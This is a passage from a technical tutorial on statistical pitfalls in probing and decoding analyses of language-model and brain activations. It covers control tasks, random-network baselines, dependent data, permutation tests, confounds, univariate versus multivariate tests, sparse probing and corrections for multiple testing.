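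Low selectivity is ambiguous too, because control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. The same linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to word identity being harder to read from the second layer, so that the probe relies on it less there. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found the same ambiguity with a method that obtains the tags by prompting the language model. The method reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that, because a control task's labels are random, a representation can't encode the task. The doubt is justified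 because a random tag is still a function of the word, and the activations contain information about the word, so the no-information null is false for the control task as well.

A more direct safeguard is to test the probe only on words that are absent from the training set. A probe that has only memorised tags then scores at chance, and a probe can predict real tags only from something that words of the same category share. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give the equivalent advice for images. A decoder trained on the retina's responses to particular photographs of cats and dogs would recognise new responses to the same photographs, though the retina doesn't group animals by species. Only a test on different cats and dogs can show that the two categories are separable. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson, 2016) leaves the test object out of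 the training data by default.

### Networks with random weights

Running the same probe on an untrained network is another way to find out how much of its accuracy is due to the network's training. Hewitt and Liang did this with an untrained recurrent network that took ELMo's trained word vectors as input. A linear probe for grammatical category reached 96.3% accuracy on this network, against 96.6% on ELMo's second contextual layer. But its selectivity was only 20.6 on the untrained network, compared with 31.4 on ELMo, which suggests that it relied more on word identity in the untrained network. Because a probe can reach similar accuracy on two networks for different reasons, the small difference in accuracy doesn't show that ELMo's layer had learned almost nothing about grammatical category.

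*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this baseline into a significance test. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that did not correct for multiple tests found voxels that predicted the emotional content of the pictures. To look for similar findings in language models, the paper compared probes on a trained network with the same probes on 100 copies with random weights.

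For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For grammatical category, only probes on BERT's middle layers did. Probes can detect sentiment in a random network because words such as "awful" reveal it and the network's activations still depend on the words. The sentiment result therefore doesn't show that the trained network contains no information about sentiment. The comparison with 100 random networks may also have missed a real difference, and the trained network's advantage did grow in the later layers.

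If a decoder succeeds on a random network, the information is there, so rejecting the null hypothesis of no information isn't a type-I error. Comparing a trained network with random copies tests a different null hypothesis, namely that a network of the same architecture would score equally well without training. The choice of which weights to randomise also matters. In a test on Pythia-160m, a small language model, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* kept the trained word vectors and randomised everything after them. A linear probe predicted the latitude and longitude of named places from the word vectors alone with an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38, while the trained layers improved it slightly. By the last layers, the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, so the later layers do contribute to the score, but comparing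 the trained network only with random guessing would have attributed the whole score to them.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains why linear probes work so well on random networks. Suppose each unit of a random network computes cos(wz + b), where z is a quantity between −1 and 1 and each unit has its own random w and b. No single unit equals z, but a weighted sum of enough random waves can approximate any smooth curve, including the straight line z, so a linear decoder can recover z very accurately. More generally, for any smooth enough feature and any error ε > 0, a sufficiently wide random network almost certainly has a linear readout with a mean squared error of at most ε. This result follows from earlier work on random features. A linear probe can therefore succeed even when the feature is only one of countless things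 that a weighted sum of the units could extract.

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further measurements to tell such a network from one in which the features dominate the activations:

- *Reverse predictivity* is the R² of a linear encoding model from all the features to all the units, with the errors summed over units.
- *Spectral concentration* is the share of variance in the leading principal components that a linear function of the features explains.
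- *Transfer* is a decoder's performance in a new context, as in cross-classification.

Reverse predictivity has to be interpreted against a ceiling. A linear model with r independent features can't explain more of the variance than the first r principal components contain. In a simulation with two features and 1,024 units, decoding was nearly perfect for a network with random weights and for two trained networks. But reverse predictivity was about 0.2 for the random network, 0.78 for one trained network and 0.99 for the other, which was trained with a penalty on large weights.

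Kutluozen and colleagues drew 20,000 scenes of people and animals in two visual styles and passed them through DINOv3, an image model. Linear decoders recovered twelve position coordinates with a mean R² of 0.88 from the trained model and 0.33 from a random one. Much of this gap came from the ridge penalty, which has a stronger effect on the random network's low-variance activations. When cross-validation was used to choose the penalty, the random network reached 0.66. Encoding, which predicts activations from the coordinates, separated the networks far more clearly. Its reverse predictivity was 0.18 for the trained network and 0.02 for the random one. In one of the two styles, the trained network reached 35% of its ceiling and the random network 5%. Some of the decoders also transferred between styles. With another summary of the same model's activations, the correlation between decoded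 and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles for the trained network, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one.

These results show that training made the positions a larger part of what varies in DINOv3, though still a modest one. But a decoding result can be true even when reverse predictivity is low. Feature A in the running example explains only 0.25% of the variance in the units, yet it is the only feature in the rule that generates them. Even the direction with the most variance contains only 0.38% of the total, so A reaches 66% of its ceiling. But B, which isn't in the rule, reaches 42% because it correlates with A, so the measure doesn't remove confounds.

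On two standard image benchmarks, however, random networks had higher reverse predictivity than trained ones, even though the trained networks allowed better decoding. The random networks' activations on these benchmarks varied along only a few directions, so a few features could account for much of their variance.

### Dependent examples and repeated tests

The earlier example tested one decoder on 80 held-out sentences and required 48 correct answers. That test is valid if the two classes are equally common and the sentences are independent of one another and of the training set. In many data sets the sentences are not independent, because those from the same document share a topic and a style.

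Suppose the 400 sentences come from 40 documents with ten sentences each, and a coin toss decides the label of each document. The labels then have nothing to do with the activations. If the researcher assigns 320 sentences to the training set at random, nearly every test sentence comes from a document that also has sentences in the training set. A decoder that recognises the document for 60% of the test sentences, and guesses on the rest, scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. If the researcher keeps each document's sentences together when splitting the data, the expected accuracy is 50%.

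Schreiber and Krekelberg (2013), in *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, produced this error with simulated brain scans that contained only noise. The fMRI signal changes slowly, so successive measurements resemble each other, and in many experiments they also belong to the same condition. When the researchers split individual time points at random between training and test sets, the decoder scored well above 50%. When they held out whole blocks of time, the median accuracy was 50%, but accuracies between 60% and 70% on individual data sets were not unusual. Researchers therefore need to know how widely chance scores vary, as well as where they centre.

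Dependence among test points widens that distribution even if the training set is separate. *Testing for context-dependent changes in neural encoding in naturalistic experiments* corrects for this by multiplying the estimated variance of the accuracy by an inflation factor. The factor was 46 in recordings taken from one mouse every 40 milliseconds, so 4,600 such test points would carry about as much information as 100 independent ones. The same problem arises if a researcher counts every word of a sentence as a separate test of whether the network represents the sentence's topic.

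In *cross-validation*, each part of the data serves in turn as the test set. In the leave-one-out version, each part is a single input. The training sets overlap, so the results from different parts aren't independent, which is easy to overlook. Repeating the procedure with different divisions of the data makes the test sets overlap too.

A binomial test ignores this overlap. If 15 test results are treated as 15 coin tosses, the test requires 12 successes, or 80%, for significance at the 5% level. If the researcher tests each part ten times in different combinations and enters all 150 results, the requirement falls to 86 successes, or 57%, although there are no new data. In Schreiber and Krekelberg's simulations of 1,000 data sets, the binomial test produced no false positives with 15 results per data set, but a false positive rate of 16% with 150. A t-test across the test sets exceeded the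 nominal 5% rate even without repetition. Error bars based on the spread between test sets have the same fault.

### The best layer and the wrong chance level

Probing studies often train a decoder on every layer and report the best result. Suppose the test set again has 80 sentences and no layer contains any information about the labels. If the results for BERT's twelve layers were independent, the probability that at least one layer reaches 48 correct answers would be 44%, and the best accuracy would average about 59%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the actual false-positive rate is between 44% and the 5% for a single layer. A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing the layer on a separate validation set and using the test set once.

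In a deliberately careless example, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* correlates the sentiment of 300 sentences with many principal components in every layer of a fully random BERT, without correcting for the number of tests, and finds scattered nominally significant results. According to the paper, a standard correction should remove them. The film-review probes' advantage over guessing, by contrast, was large enough to survive a correction and disappeared only in the comparison with random networks.

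Class imbalance changes the chance level. If 64 of 80 test sentences are in the past tense, a decoder that always answers "past" is 80% accurate. Testing that accuracy against a chance level of 50% would give a p-value below one in a million, even though the decoder ignores the activations.

Using 80% as the chance level instead can cause misses. A decoder that correctly classifies 70% of the sentences in each class must be using information about tense, but its 70% accuracy is below the 80% it would get by always answering "past". A decoder that guesses "past" at random 80% of the time scores 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. The correct comparison therefore depends on how the decoder behaves when it has no information. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because it is 50% for any decoder that ignores the activations. Subsampling until the classes are equal also works, but discards data.

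### The permutation test

A permutation test estimates the whole chance distribution from the data, which lets it handle all of these problems if the researcher sets it up correctly. It works as follows:

1. Run the complete analysis on the real labels and record the score T.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples and leave the activations unchanged.
3. Run the complete analysis again on the shuffled labels and record the score.
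4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. Compute p = (1 + the number of shuffled scores that are at least T) / (B + 1).

The added 1 counts the real labelling among the possible ones. If the null hypothesis is true, the real score is no more likely to be near the top than any of the shuffled ones, so p is at most 0.05 in no more than 5% of cases. This holds for any number of shuffles B, but the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.0099 with 100.

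The complete analysis includes every choice that depended on the labels. If the researcher reported the best of twelve layers, they must also select the best layer for each shuffle, so that the real maximum is compared with maxima from shuffled labels. *Spectral and Directed Connectivity EEG Markers for Classifying Alzheimer’s Disease, Frontotemporal Dementia*, a study of brain recordings, repeats feature selection and classifier tuning for each of 1,000 shuffles. Shuffling leaves the class sizes unchanged, so the chance distribution also reflects any class imbalance.

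Shuffling requires the labels to be *exchangeable*, meaning that if the null is true, every labelling the shuffle can produce is as probable as the real one, given the activations. In the example with 40 documents, shuffling single sentences would violate this, because all the sentences in a document have the same real label but can get different shuffled ones. Schreiber and Krekelberg found that shuffling single time points gave too many false positives for this reason. Under the real labels, neighbouring measurements tend to be classified correctly or incorrectly together, which makes the real accuracy more variable than the shuffled accuracies. Shuffling whole blocks brought the false-positive rate back to 5%.

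The equivalent for the documents is to shuffle the 40 labels and give all ten sentences of a document the same new label. This requires enough documents, because with only six, three in each class, there are 20 possible labellings and p can't fall below 0.05, however many sentences each document contains.

For a feature that varies within documents, such as tense, the researcher can shuffle labels separately inside each document to test whether the activations predict tense beyond what the document reveals. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of restricted shuffle as a control task for probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The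 control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and label but removes any other. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than their controls, with average AUROC differences of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and position can't account for those differences. An unrestricted shuffle could not have ruled out position as the explanation, because it would have removed the positional clue as well.

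### Accuracy has no sign

Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in Multivariate Pattern Analysis*, identified a problem with averaging decoding results over people. Suppose 20 people each apply two rules, X and Y, in a scanner. Ten find X harder and ten find Y harder, so difficulty is balanced over the group. A brain area responds to difficulty but not to the rules, so its activity differs between X and Y by one standard deviation of the noise, positive in ten people and negative in the other ten.

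A univariate analysis averages the signed differences across people and gets zero. But a decoder trained separately for each person can use the difference in either direction, and in the ideal case it reaches 69.1% accuracy for everyone. A researcher might then conclude that the area represents the rules in a pattern too fine for univariate analysis to detect.

Todd and colleagues found what appeared to be this error in their own data. Decoding seemed to show that the prefrontal cortex represented rules, while univariate analysis found nothing there. The decoding effect disappeared once they controlled for each person's difference in reaction time between the rules. Researchers who use decoding therefore have to balance a confound within each person or remove its effect before training the decoder, because balancing it across the group is not enough.

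Whether this counts as a false positive depends on the claim. *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function* (Hebart and Baker, 2017) contrasts an activation-based approach, which looks for higher or lower activity, with an information-based one, which counts any measurable difference between conditions. In the rule example, the area contains information about which rule a person is using, because the rules differ in difficulty for that person. As with feature B, the error is rejecting the null hypothesis of no contribution.

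The same can happen when researchers train a network several times from different random starting weights, or *seeds*, and average the probing accuracies. It requires a confound whose direction varies between seeds. For example, half of the networks might be less certain about past-tense sentences and half about present-tense ones. If the activations reflect uncertainty, a decoder can predict tense in every network, although the average difference in uncertainty is zero. But if every network receives the same sentences, in which "yesterday" always goes with the past tense, the confound has the same direction in every network. Averaging then doesn't remove it from signed effects or from accuracies; only better stimuli or an explicit control can.

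Comparing signed effects between seeds also requires a quantity that means the same thing in each network. Uncertainty about the output qualifies, but the activation of unit 17 doesn't, because there is no reason to expect unit 17 to have the same role in networks trained from different starting weights.

A decoder's expected accuracy is above chance when it can use information in a network and at chance, not below it, when there is none, so a single network can raise a group's average above chance. Suppose a feature is decodable with 90% accuracy in one network out of ten and only at the chance level of 50% in the other nine. The average is 54%. With 80 new test sentences for each network, that is an expected 432 correct answers out of 800, which gives a p-value of 0.013. This result justifies rejecting the hypothesis that none of the networks contains the information, but it doesn't show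 that networks of this kind usually do, and the individual accuracies would make that clear.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue that decoding is conservative partly by comparing it with multivariate analysis of variance (MANOVA), which tests whether the average activation patterns of two conditions differ. MANOVA assumes that the noise is multivariate normal. This assumption is often false, and the test can then produce more false positives than its nominal rate. Decoding's advantage depends on using test data that are independent of the training data and comparing the score with the right chance distribution. Schreiber and Krekelberg's binomial test had a false-positive rate of 16% even though every decoder was tested on blocks excluded from its training data.

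## Why modelling one unit at a time misses distributed features

A univariate encoding analysis fits a separate regression to each unit in a layer, with the features as predictors. To get a t value for each feature in each unit, the researcher divides the fitted weight by its standard error, which is the typical distance between a fitted weight and the true one when the inputs are only a sample. The researcher compares each t value with a threshold corrected for the number of units, and reports the units that pass. This works well when a few units respond strongly to a feature, but it can miss nearly all of the responding units when many respond weakly.

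### One test per unit

Suppose first that tense (A) is the only feature in the model. Each unit's true weight has a magnitude of 0.05. With 400 sentences and a noise standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 1/√400 = 0.05, so the expected t is 1.0 in magnitude. The Bonferroni threshold for 768 units is about 3.99, so a unit passes only if noise adds roughly three standard errors to its real effect, which has a probability of 0.14%. On average, 1.07 of the 768 units pass, and in about a third of samples none do. Yet a decoder with ideal weights reaches 91.7% accuracy on the same activations.

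If one unit does survive, it is likely to mislead the researcher. Its fitted weight has to be at least 0.20, four times the true value, so tense will appear to explain about 4% of the unit's variance when it really explains 0.25%. With 400 new sentences, the same unit would again have only a 0.14% chance of passing. The unit does carry tense, but so do the other 767, and only chance distinguishes it from them.

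Adding B to the model makes A even harder to detect. Because A and B have a correlation of 0.8, the regression has less independent variation for estimating A's weight, and the standard error grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − 0.8²) = 1.67. The expected t for A falls to 0.6 and the expected number of survivors to 0.27.

More data would help. With A alone in the model, about 9,300 sentences would give each unit an 80% chance of passing, and with both features it would take about 26,000. That is too many for a person in a scanner, but a language model can process them quickly, so researchers studying networks can partly solve the problem of low power by using more inputs. The number they need rises steeply as a feature becomes more distributed, though. If the same information about tense were spread evenly over 7,680 units, an ideal decoder would still reach 91.7%, but the single-unit tests would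 need about 115,000 sentences.

### Pooling the evidence

The alternative is to combine the units before testing. The researcher squares the 768 t values, so that positive and negative effects both count, and adds them up:

S = t₁² + t₂² + … + t₇₆₈²

If the units carry no information about tense, each squared t averages about 1, so the expected sum is 768, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 768), or about 39. In the running example, each squared t averages 1 + 1² = 2, because the real effect adds to the chance variation, so the expected sum is 1,536. That is almost 20 standard deviations above the sum expected by chance. The same regressions yielded only about one significant unit when each unit was tested separately. The test on the sum would have 80% power even with 55 sentences.

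*Decoding information in the human hippocampus* points out that needing only one test is an advantage in brain imaging too, though in theory a single voxel would be enough to tell two memories apart if it were consistently more active for one than for the other.

How the researcher pools the units matters. Hebart and Baker note that classical univariate studies combine voxels by averaging over a region or blurring the image, which assumes that neighbouring voxels respond in the same direction. If all the signs sⱼ in the running example were +1, the average activation of the layer would have an expected t of 27.7 for tense. If half of them were −1, the effects would cancel and the average would carry no information about tense. The sum of squares is 1,536 in both cases.

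The standard deviation of 39 is correct only if the units' noise is independent, which it won't be in a real network. If the noise in every pair of units had a correlation of 0.3, a sum above 834 would occur about a quarter of the time under the no-information null, instead of 5% of the time. A permutation test avoids this problem because shuffling the labels leaves each sentence's activation vector intact, so the shuffled sums reflect the real correlations between units.

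Pooling also does not solve the problem of confounds. If B is the only feature in the model, its expected sum is about 1,260, so the test detects B as well. When the model includes both features, B's expected sum drops to 768, the value expected by chance, while A's is about 1,044, still seven standard deviations above chance. A pooled encoding analysis can therefore distinguish a distributed feature from one that is only correlated with it, if the model includes both. Hebart and Baker think that several older methods that predict many voxels jointly, such as canonical correlation analysis, have similar potential to decoding. They attribute the limited use of these methods partly to the methods' assumptions about noise and to the difficulty of fitting more parameters than there are measurements.

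### The choice of axes

Some information would remain hidden from single-unit tests however many sentences the researcher used. Take two units that share the same noise e:

x₁ = 0.05 · A + e  
x₂ = e

Tense explains 0.25% of the variance in the first unit and none in the second. But x₁ − x₂ = 0.05 · A, so a decoder that subtracts the second unit from the first decodes tense perfectly. With enough data, a univariate analysis would correctly find a tiny effect in the first unit and none in the second, but its results would not suggest that the two units together determine tense. Kriegeskorte and Douglas illustrate this with a pair of voxels, one of which contains only noise but helps the classifier by cancelling the noise in the other.

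*Complementary benefits of multivariate and hierarchical models for identifying individual differences* found a related pattern in recordings of the human prefrontal cortex, where most of the variation from trial to trial lay along a single direction. The paper reports that the univariate contrast mainly measured activity along that noisy direction, while the multivariate weights largely avoided it.

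Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would also change the result in the two-unit example. The new units would be (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, and tense would predict the second one perfectly, with an R² of 1, although the activations would contain the same information as before.

For a layer of any size, let R be a rotation, so that the new activations are Rx. A decoder with weights w on the old axes makes identical predictions with weights Rw on the new ones, because rotating two vectors together leaves their weighted sum unchanged:

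(Rw)ᵀ(Rx) = wᵀRᵀRx = wᵀx

An unregularised linear decoder performs equally well on any set of axes. If the researcher doesn't first rescale each unit separately, rotating the axes doesn't affect the performance of ridge regression either, because rotation doesn't change the sum of the squared weights.

A univariate analysis has no such stability. In the running example, the researcher could choose new axes so that the first one points along the sign pattern sⱼ. The first new unit is then 1.386 · A plus noise of variance 1, and the other 767 contain only noise. Tense explains 66% of the variance in the first unit, and its expected t is 27.7. On the old axes the researcher would have concluded that tense is nearly absent from the layer, and on the new ones that a single unit is dedicated to it. Decoding accuracy is 91.7% either way. The pooled sum has the same expected value too, because one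 squared t of about 769 and 767 averaging 1 again add up to 1,536. (With unequal noise in different units, the sum of squared t values would change somewhat, but the share of the whole layer's variance that tense explains would not.)

Whether this matters depends on whether the network's design makes its axes different from other directions. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) explain this for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. The layers of a transformer communicate through the *residual stream*, a running total to which each layer adds its output. They read from the stream and write to it through matrices of weights. Apart from complications in the steps that normalise the activations, rotating the stream and adjusting the matrices to compensate would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Nothing in this design would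 make unit 17 more meaningful than any other direction. BERT's 768 numbers per layer are the values of such a stream, so a failure to find a single unit that encodes tense may only reflect the arbitrary choice of axes.

Unlike the residual stream, the *neurons* inside a transformer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks have what Gurnee and colleagues call a *privileged basis*. The network applies a fixed non-linear function to each neuron's input separately, so rotating the inputs first would change the result. This makes single neurons more likely, though not certain, to correspond to meaningful features. Gurnee and colleagues also allow that quirks of optimisation may align features with the axes of the residual stream, even though its design gives no reason to expect this.

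### Counting the units a feature needs

Even with privileged axes, a network may have more features to represent than it has neurons. It can represent them all by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call *superposition*. A single neuron will then respond to several unrelated features, and a univariate encoding model that includes only one of them treats the rest of the neuron's activity as noise.

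Gurnee and colleagues measured how widely features are spread with *sparse probing*. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that can use at most k neurons. The researcher fits the best probe for increasing values of k, starting at 1, and measures how quickly performance on held-out data improves. If one neuron does nearly as well as hundreds, the feature is concentrated in that neuron. In the running example, performance would rise slowly, since even 100 units give only 69.1% accuracy. On the rotated axes, one unit would give the full 91.7%. The number of units needed is therefore informative only if the axes are informative, which is why Gurnee and colleagues probed MLP neurons.

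Choosing the neurons is hard because there are about 75 million ways to pick three units out of 768. For small k, Gurnee and colleagues used an algorithm that can prove that it has found the best subset. For larger k, they started with many neurons and repeatedly retrained the probe on those with the largest weights. To save time, both methods began by keeping only the neurons whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without the feature. This first step is itself a univariate test, so it would discard a unit like x₂ above, which has no average difference and is useful only for cancelling noise. The counts could therefore be too high for features that depend on such units.

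They applied the method to more than 100 features in seven language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, many features, such as the compound "social security", depended on small combinations of neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases. Middle layers contained neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties of the text, such as whether it is Python code. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but this varied by feature. As models grew, some features acquired a dedicated neuron, some split into more specific features, and others did not change.

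Gurnee and colleagues call the middle-layer neurons only "seemingly" dedicated, because a neuron can respond to something slightly different from the labelled feature. They check for this using *precision*, the share of inputs flagged by the probe that have the feature, and *recall*, the share of inputs with the feature that the probe flags. A neuron for French nouns would detect French with high precision but low recall, while a neuron for politics in general would detect politicians with high recall but low precision. The measures depend on the comparison examples. If the examples without the feature are random words, few of which refer to people, the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from a neuron for people.

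Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that a sparse probe's limited capacity keeps it from memorising correlated patterns. This may be true of patterns that require many units, but a sparse probe can still rely on a confound that affects just one. On the rotated axes of the running example, a single-unit probe would predict B with 83.4% accuracy, the same as the full decoder.

Much of the later work on language models no longer assumes that neurons are the right axes. Sparse autoencoders, for example, learn a large set of directions from the activations and describe each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. Researchers can then test which learned direction responds to a feature, but the result depends on which directions the autoencoder happened to learn.

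### Networks with a known code

Researchers rarely know which units of a real network carry a feature, so they can't easily count how many a method has missed. Cox and Rogers, in *Finding Distributed Needles in Neural Haystacks* (2021), avoided this problem by building small networks with a known code. They trained ten networks, identical except for their random starting weights, to reproduce 72 input patterns. The patterns were split evenly between two categories, which stood for something like faces and places. They added random noise to every unit's activation to imitate brain scans.

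Some of the input and output units had an *independent code*, in which each unit was slightly but reliably more active for one category. The hidden units had a *distributed code*, in which patterns from the same category produced similar activity across the whole group, but the response of any one unit varied arbitrarily from network to network. Other units carried no information about the category. Cox and Rogers tried two spatial arrangements of the hidden units, with the informative units either side by side or scattered over four regions among uninformative units.

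They compared four established methods and then added one of their own:

- *Univariate contrast* averaged each unit with its neighbours and tested whether the two categories differed there across the ten networks.
- *Searchlight* analysis trained a separate classifier on each small neighbourhood of units.
- A *ridge* classifier used all the units, with a penalty on the squared weights.
- A *LASSO* classifier used all the units, with a penalty on the absolute weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero.
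- *SOS LASSO*, the new method, fitted all ten networks together and favoured solutions whose non-zero weights lay in the same neighbourhoods.

| Method | Independent code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| Univariate contrast | Found, including its direction | Missed |
| Searchlight (best size) | About half found | Almost all found when side by side, missed when scattered |
| Ridge | Not distinguished from uninformative units | Not distinguished from uninformative units |
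| LASSO | One unit found | Two units found |
| SOS LASSO | Much of it found | Almost all found in both arrangements |

The univariate method failed on the hidden units both because it tested units separately and because it averaged over neighbours and over networks, which cancels effects with opposite signs. A test of individual units within one network might have detected some of these effects. Averaging over networks is the more relevant problem for researchers who train a network from several random seeds.

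The multivariate methods had the opposite weakness. The ridge and LASSO classifiers predicted the category of new patterns better than chance, but their weights did not identify all the informative units. Their accuracies, 59.2% and 57.2%, did not differ significantly. Ridge gave every unit some weight, and informative units were no more likely than others to have large weights. LASSO selected no uninformative units but left out most of the informative ones. Once it has enough units to predict the category, adding another with similar information increases the penalty but barely improves the prediction. Neither classifier's accuracy showed which units carried the category, or how many.

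SOS LASSO reached 68.3% by adding a grouping penalty, calculated for each neighbourhood as the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Two weights of size 1 add √2 ≈ 1.41 to the penalty if they are in the same neighbourhood and 1 + 1 = 2 if they are in separate ones. The penalty suited the simulation well because even the scattered hidden units occupied the same four regions in every network. In most layers of a language model, the order of the units is arbitrary, so neither this penalty nor a searchlight has an obvious equivalent. Researchers would need another basis for grouping units, such as membership in the same component of the network.

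Cox and Rogers then applied the methods to fMRI scans of ten people looking at pictures of celebrities, famous places and objects. The univariate, searchlight and LASSO analyses all located the difference between faces and other pictures towards the back and underside of the brain, near areas researchers already associate with faces and places. SOS LASSO found a network that extended over all four lobes. Its accuracy, 86.8%, was about the same as LASSO's 88.6%, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either map.

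To check that the additional areas carried real information, Cox and Rogers trained new classifiers that excluded the known face and place areas, and these reached 87%. LASSO had selected no consistent areas in the frontal and parietal lobes when it had the whole brain, but it still reached 82.2% when it could use only those lobes. A weight of zero in a LASSO decoder is therefore poor evidence that a unit carries no information. SOS LASSO also gave a much more localised map for places, which makes it unlikely that the method produces widespread maps regardless of the data.

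These checks show that the information is widespread, but it may not be about faces themselves. All the faces belonged to celebrities, and recognising a celebrity brings to mind a name and facts about the person. Activity related to those associations would distinguish faces from objects just as well, in the same way that units carrying only tense predict "yesterday".

### Distributed codes with a single dimension

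When a decoder succeeds where single-voxel tests fail, neuroscientists have often inferred that the brain uses a *multidimensional code*, in which activity varies along several directions that each carry different information. Davis, LaRocque and colleagues (2014), in *What do differences between multi-voxel and univariate analysis mean?*, used simulations to show that this inference fails, because the same contrast can arise when every voxel responds to the same single variable.

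The running example is such a case. All 768 units respond to tense alone, and their average activations for the two tenses differ along a single direction, yet the single-unit tests miss the tense difference that the decoder detects.

Davis and colleagues considered group studies, where variation between people produces the contrast in another way. Suppose 20 people each do two tasks, and the difference in a brain region's average activity between the tasks has a mean of 0.1 across people and a standard deviation of 0.5. A univariate test compares this mean with the variation between people and gives a t of about 0.9, far from significant. Within each person, the difference between tasks also varies across the region's 100 voxels, with a standard deviation of 0.3 around that person's average. If each voxel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, a decoder trained on one person's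 data could use this variation across voxels to tell the tasks apart with about 93% accuracy. As in the earlier example of the two rules, variation between people doesn't affect such a decoder.

In *fMRI*, a magazine article on the study, Neuroskeptic adds that brain imaging already assumes that voxels differ, since otherwise the brain would look uniform. A decoder's success may therefore reveal nothing new about the code.

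Davis and colleagues' argument limits what researchers can conclude from comparing the two kinds of test, but it does not affect the decoding result itself. They recommend testing the number of dimensions directly. In a neural network, one way to do this is to remove the direction that a decoder for the feature relies on and train a second decoder on what is left. In the running example, removing the exact direction given by the signs sⱼ would leave the second decoder at chance on tense. If the direction were only estimated, some information about tense would remain, so the second decoder's success after one removal would not by itself prove that there are several dimensions.

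### Finding selective units

For some questions, the univariate analysis is the better choice. Compare two layers of 768 units. In the first, one unit responds to tense with an effect of 0.5 and the others don't respond. In the second, 100 units each respond with an effect of 0.05. An ideal decoder reads tense from either layer with 69.1% accuracy, and the expected pooled sum is 868 for both, so neither measure can distinguish the layers. Single-unit tests can distinguish them. With 400 sentences, the selective unit in the first layer has an expected t of 10 and is almost certain to pass the Bonferroni threshold, while probably no unit in the second layer will pass.

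The univariate analysis can also be more powerful. If the selective unit's effect were 0.25, its expected t would be 5 and it would have an 84% chance of passing. The pooled test would detect it only about 15% of the time, because the 767 irrelevant units add so much chance variation to the sum.

Each fitted weight also has a sign, and a researcher can compare the weights of several features in the same unit. In Cox and Rogers's simulation, the univariate contrast recovered the independent code and showed which category each unit preferred, while the best searchlight found only half of that code and did not show the units' preferences. Dedicated neurons of the kind that Gurnee and colleagues describe in the middle layers of language models suit this analysis, since each neuron's effect is large and its axis is likely to be meaningful.

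## False positives in encoding models

An encoding model can include a suspected confound alongside the feature being tested, but it can still produce false positives for several reasons. The simplest is that encoding analyses often involve many tests.

### Correcting for the number of tests

BERT has 12 layers of 768 units, so testing nine features in every unit takes 768 × 12 × 9 = 82,944 tests. If the activations contained no information about any of the features, about 4,147 tests would still be significant at the 5% level, or roughly 460 apparently selective units for each feature.

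The Bonferroni correction counts a result as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/82,944, or about 0.0000006, which requires a t of about 5 in magnitude. This guarantees that the probability of one or more false positives across all the tests is at most 5%, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, which here is 0.05. This bound doesn't require the tests to be independent, so the guarantee also holds for correlated units.

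*Holm's method* gives the same guarantee with slightly more power. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The gain is negligible with 82,944 tests, but useful if the researcher has cut the number of tests in advance. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which uses language models to predict brain responses, averages each model's score over all twelve layers instead of choosing the best layer. That leaves three comparisons on each of four benchmarks, and the paper applies the Holm correction across those twelve tests.

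*False-discovery-rate control* accepts some false positives as long as they make up a small share of the findings. The standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and declares the first k tests significant. The expected share of false positives among the significant results is then at most 5%. The proof requires the tests to be independent or to have certain kinds of positive dependence. A version that covers any dependence divides the threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 12 here.

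This guarantee applies to the list as a whole, which can mislead a researcher who reads only part of it. Suppose 1,000 of the 82,944 tests have large real effects, all for tense. The procedure will accept p-values up to about 0.0006, which lets in about 52 false positives. They make up 5% of the list, as intended. But each of the other eight features, which no unit encodes, gets about six of them, so every result listed for those features is false. For claims about individual features, running the procedure on each feature separately is safer.

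A *maximum-statistic permutation test* gives the same kind of protection as Bonferroni but accounts for correlations between units. The researcher shuffles the sets of nine labels among the sentences, reruns all 82,944 tests, and records only the largest absolute t. After many shuffles, the researcher sets the threshold at the value that 5% of these maxima exceed. If BERT's twelve layers were exact copies of one another, only 6,912 of the tests would be distinct. If those were independent, the permutation threshold would be about 4.5, while the Bonferroni threshold would still be 5.

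This shuffle tests the null hypothesis of no information. To test what feature B adds beyond tense, the researcher has to shuffle B's labels separately within each tense.

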